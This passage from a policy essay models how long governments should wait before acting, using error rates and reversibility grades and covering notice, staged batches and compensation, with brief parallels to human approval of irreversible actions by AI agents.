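In the table, a mistake that costs ten times as much justifies only 23 more days of waiting. Most of the benefit comes early. A one-day wait, roughly what ICE's memo on third countries usually allows, catches about 10% of the mistakes, a ten-day wait 63%, and a thirty-day wait 95%.

How quickly people find mistakes matters more than the exact length of the wait. The figures in *Mathews* allow a rough estimate for disability benefits in the 1970s. About three-quarters of the known mistakes came to light at the first review, half of those within two months, so the system caught about 38% of them in 60 days. That is around 0.8% a day instead of 10%. At that rate, the first day of waiting in the $10,000 example saves $3.90 and costs $5, so it is best not to wait at all. A faster review would cut the expected loss from $500 to $165, which changing the waiting period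 alone could not do.

A delay catches mistakes only if someone looks for them while it lasts. If the IRS had held its file of addresses for ICE until Christmas without reviewing the matches, it would have sent the same addresses. A useful delay should therefore begin with a notice, in a language the person reads, that gives the reason for the action, the facts behind it and whom to contact. Where a notice would defeat the purpose, as with an arrest, someone else has to do the checking, as a judge does when considering a warrant without telling the suspect.

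An agency can also reduce *D* instead of waiting longer. It might keep a dismissed worker's post open for 60 days, or save a copy of each record before changing it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, apply this idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. They count an action as fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The agent must confirm that it has a saved copy before it acts, or the action keeps its stricter grade. Restoring the copy can still do damage. In their tests, restoring an entire saved file erased a colleague's later changes.

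### Why a decision is better than a timer for irreversible acts

The last row of the table is too optimistic, because some mistakes would never surface during a wait. A detainee may not understand the notice, or may have no lawyer. If a fifth of the mistakes are of this kind and each costs $1 million, the expected loss stays above $10,000 per action even after years of waiting. A hearing that costs $500 and finds half of these hidden mistakes would reduce that loss by $5,000.

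If nobody does anything, an action on a timer also takes effect, while one that needs approval does not. The person affected may be silent because she agrees, or because the letter went to an old address. *Mathews* allowed the government to act on the paperwork partly because disability decisions rest on written medical reports. A claim that someone will face torture in a country she has never been to depends much more on her own account.

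### A form of delay for each grade

The table matches the grades of reversibility to four forms of delay. It divides irreversible actions by severity, which the grades do not measure.

| Grade | Form of delay | If nobody responds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Act, then correct | The action stands until someone reports a mistake | Overpayment to a state |
| Reversible at a cost | Notice and a short hold | The action takes effect when the hold ends | Dismissal, stopped cash benefit |
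| Irreversible, limited harm | Approval before taking effect | The action does not take effect | Short detention after a face-recognition match |
| Irreversible, grave harm | No execution by software alone | Nothing happens, because software can only suggest the action | Cut in home care, lethal force |

Under "act, then correct," the agency must still tell people what it did and fix mistakes within days. Under a hold, an objection should pause the action until someone has considered it. Otherwise, a person could answer a dismissal notice carefully and still lose the job before anyone considered the answer. One approval can cover a list of cases if the official has time to read them. For the most serious actions, a named person must examine each case and order the act, and in many such cases that person should be a judge.

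Some actions need to move up a row. The government can reverse many removals abroad, but *D* must include the chance that it cannot. Even a 1% chance of a loss worth $10 million adds $100,000 to *D*, enough to justify a 46-day wait in the model. A person who credibly fears death or torture should therefore get a decision before removal, not just a short hold.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI agents, in which they carry out harmless steps freely, tell the user about recoverable ones so that the user can undo them, and wait for explicit approval of irreversible or high-stakes ones. If the user doesn't answer in time, the guide suggests that the agent ask again, choose a safe default or stop.

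Approvals work only if they are rare enough for people to take them seriously. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" by reflex. Anthropic, which sells AI agents, estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions were irreversible. It had its own model classify the actions, about half of which were software engineering. If the estimate is right, asking for approval of each irreversible action would interrupt few tasks. In an immigration agency, a much larger share of actions is hard to undo, so approving each one would require many more officials, whose salaries belong in *c*.

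### Releasing a batch in stages

To keep one fault from reaching a whole batch, the agency can act on a small random group, check the results, and only then continue. If software selects 10,000 people and is wrong about 3% of them, a random group of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. At half an hour per file, staff can check the group in 50 hours, while the whole batch would take 5,000.

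If one faulty rule caused the mistakes, the agency can correct it before it affects the other 9,900 people. If the mistakes are scattered, the agency learns from the group only roughly how many there are. It can also miss rare faults if the group is small. With an error rate of 0.5%, 100 cases would include at least one mistake only 39% of the time, so the next group should be larger, perhaps 1,000.

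The first group must be chosen at random, because a fault that affects people with two surnames may not appear among the first 100 names in a list sorted by age. For irreversible actions, the agency should check the first group before anything takes effect. Otherwise it may find faults only after they have harmed people.

Stages are good at catching errors. They would have done less to stop the humanities grant terminations, because DOGE staff intended them. For deliberate actions like these, a pause is useful mainly because it gives the people affected time to go to court.

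### When waiting does the lasting harm

The strongest objection to delay is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Food aid that arrives a month late does not undo the hunger a family has already gone through. Martin and colleagues note that states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the COVID-19 pandemic, but less than 60% when claims surged. They also cite tens of thousands of veterans who died while waiting for approval of their applications for care, though many of them would have died anyway.

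A spending rule at the Department of Homeland Security shows how an approval requirement can go wrong. In 2025 Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, required her personal approval for every contract and grant over $100,000. After floods hit central Texas that July, four officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said the rule had held up the agency's response almost immediately (Cohen and Williams, *FEMA's response to Texas flood slowed by Noem's cost controls*). A letter from House Oversight Democrats (2025) cited reports that Noem did not authorize search and rescue teams until 72 hours after the flooding began.

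Noem called such claims "absolutely false" in an interview reported by The Hill, and said the disaster agency was there within a few hours. Evidence of a wider slowdown also comes from her political opponents, but it is more detailed. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee minority staff counted 1,034 contracts, grants and disaster awards that the rule had delayed or left pending by September 8, 2025. The average request took three weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that news reports had also linked the rule to unstaffed call centers.

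The rule sorted spending by price and did not account for the harm a delay would cause. If the department overpays for a rescue team, it can dispute the bill later, but it can't save someone who drowned during the delay. In the model, an emergency makes *c* so large that the best wait is zero.

This objection rules out delaying every government action, but not a rule that compares the harm from acting with the harm from waiting. Sunstein makes the same point about the environment, where either choice can do permanent damage, and concludes that "wait and learn" makes sense only if little is lost by deferring. For benefits, that usually means making payments quickly and being slow to stop them. When both choices may do lasting harm, as when officials suspect that a child is in danger at home, the agency can act provisionally and have a judge review the case within days.

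### When officials choose the wrong grade

Officials may put an action in the wrong grade, by mistake or because a lower grade is convenient. People who study the subject disagree even about email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists sending one among the recoverable actions, while Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible one. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in their most restrictive class, even if the sender can delete it. Sufi also reviewed 148 of the draft grades in their registry of software tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. His grades matched the draft for 75 tools, and he rated 67 as harder to undo and six as easier.

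Government errors can last for years. Three years after the decision in *Nken v. Holder*, the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged in a letter of correction that lower courts had relied on the decision's passage about returns when they considered other requests to pause removals.

In the model, overestimating how easily an action can be undone costs more than underestimating it. If a wrong action truly costs $1 million but the agency believes it costs $10,000, the agency waits 23 days instead of 69, and its expected loss is $5,115 instead of $395. If the true cost is $10,000 and the agency believes it is $1 million, it waits 69 days instead of 23, and its expected loss is $346 instead of $165. An action that nobody has classified should therefore start in the strictest class, which is also the default in Waghmare and Sufi's system. The agency could then get it moved to a less strict class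 by showing records of completed refunds, reinstatements or returns.

Someone outside the agency should also set the minimum wait. The agency bears most of the burden of waiting, while other people bear most of the harm from its mistakes, so it will tend to choose too short a wait. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) argue that timing rules can keep lawmakers from putting their own interests above the public's and can reduce poor deliberation. Their argument is about legislation, but it applies at least as well to agencies.

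### Many small harms

In the model, a mistake that costs $1,000 does not justify a wait, but if an agency acts on 100,000 people and is wrong about 5% of them, the total loss is $5 million. A longer wait would not help, because its cost also multiplies by 100,000. Checking a sample can help, because its cost hardly depends on the size of the batch. If staff time costs $50 an hour, reviewing 100 files at half an hour each costs $2,500, which is small compared with the millions that finding a fault could save.

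Large batches can also slow down corrections. If 5,000 people object in the same week, an office that normally answers in ten days may need months, and mistakes that were easy to undo become harder to undo. An agency should therefore not send out more actions in a week than it could correct in a few weeks if they all proved wrong.

### Paying compensation instead

Acting at once and compensating the people wrongly harmed is cheaper than waiting only when mistakes are rare, minor or very slow to find. In the model, an agency wrongly harms 5% of the people it acts against. If each mistake costs $1,000, compensation averages $50 per action, and no wait would reduce that loss. If each mistake costs $10,000, compensation averages $500 per action, while the best wait reduces the loss to $165.

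Compensation also has to reach people, which took years after Robodebt, and money cannot make up for some losses. But unlike a waiting period, a duty to pay compensation makes the agency bear some of *D* itself, which gives it a reason to check its work even when no rule requires a delay.

### Estimating the error rate

Agencies rarely know *p* or *r*, and a formula with invented inputs could make a bad guess look scientific. *D* is often no easier to estimate, because it puts a price on things that money cannot replace. But the best wait is not very sensitive to *p*. If staff check 400 random cases and find 20 mistakes, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. In the $10,000 example, the best wait would then be between 18 and 26 days.

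*r* has more influence, and an agency can measure it with a second sample. If 20 of 400 cases are wrong when the notices go out, and 4 of another 400 are still wrong after 23 days, the wait caught about 80% of the mistakes, or 7% of the remaining mistakes each day. Counting complaints would give a different answer because it leaves out people who never complained. Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly set aside a random sample of AI outputs for people to check, and agencies could get both numbers from the same files.
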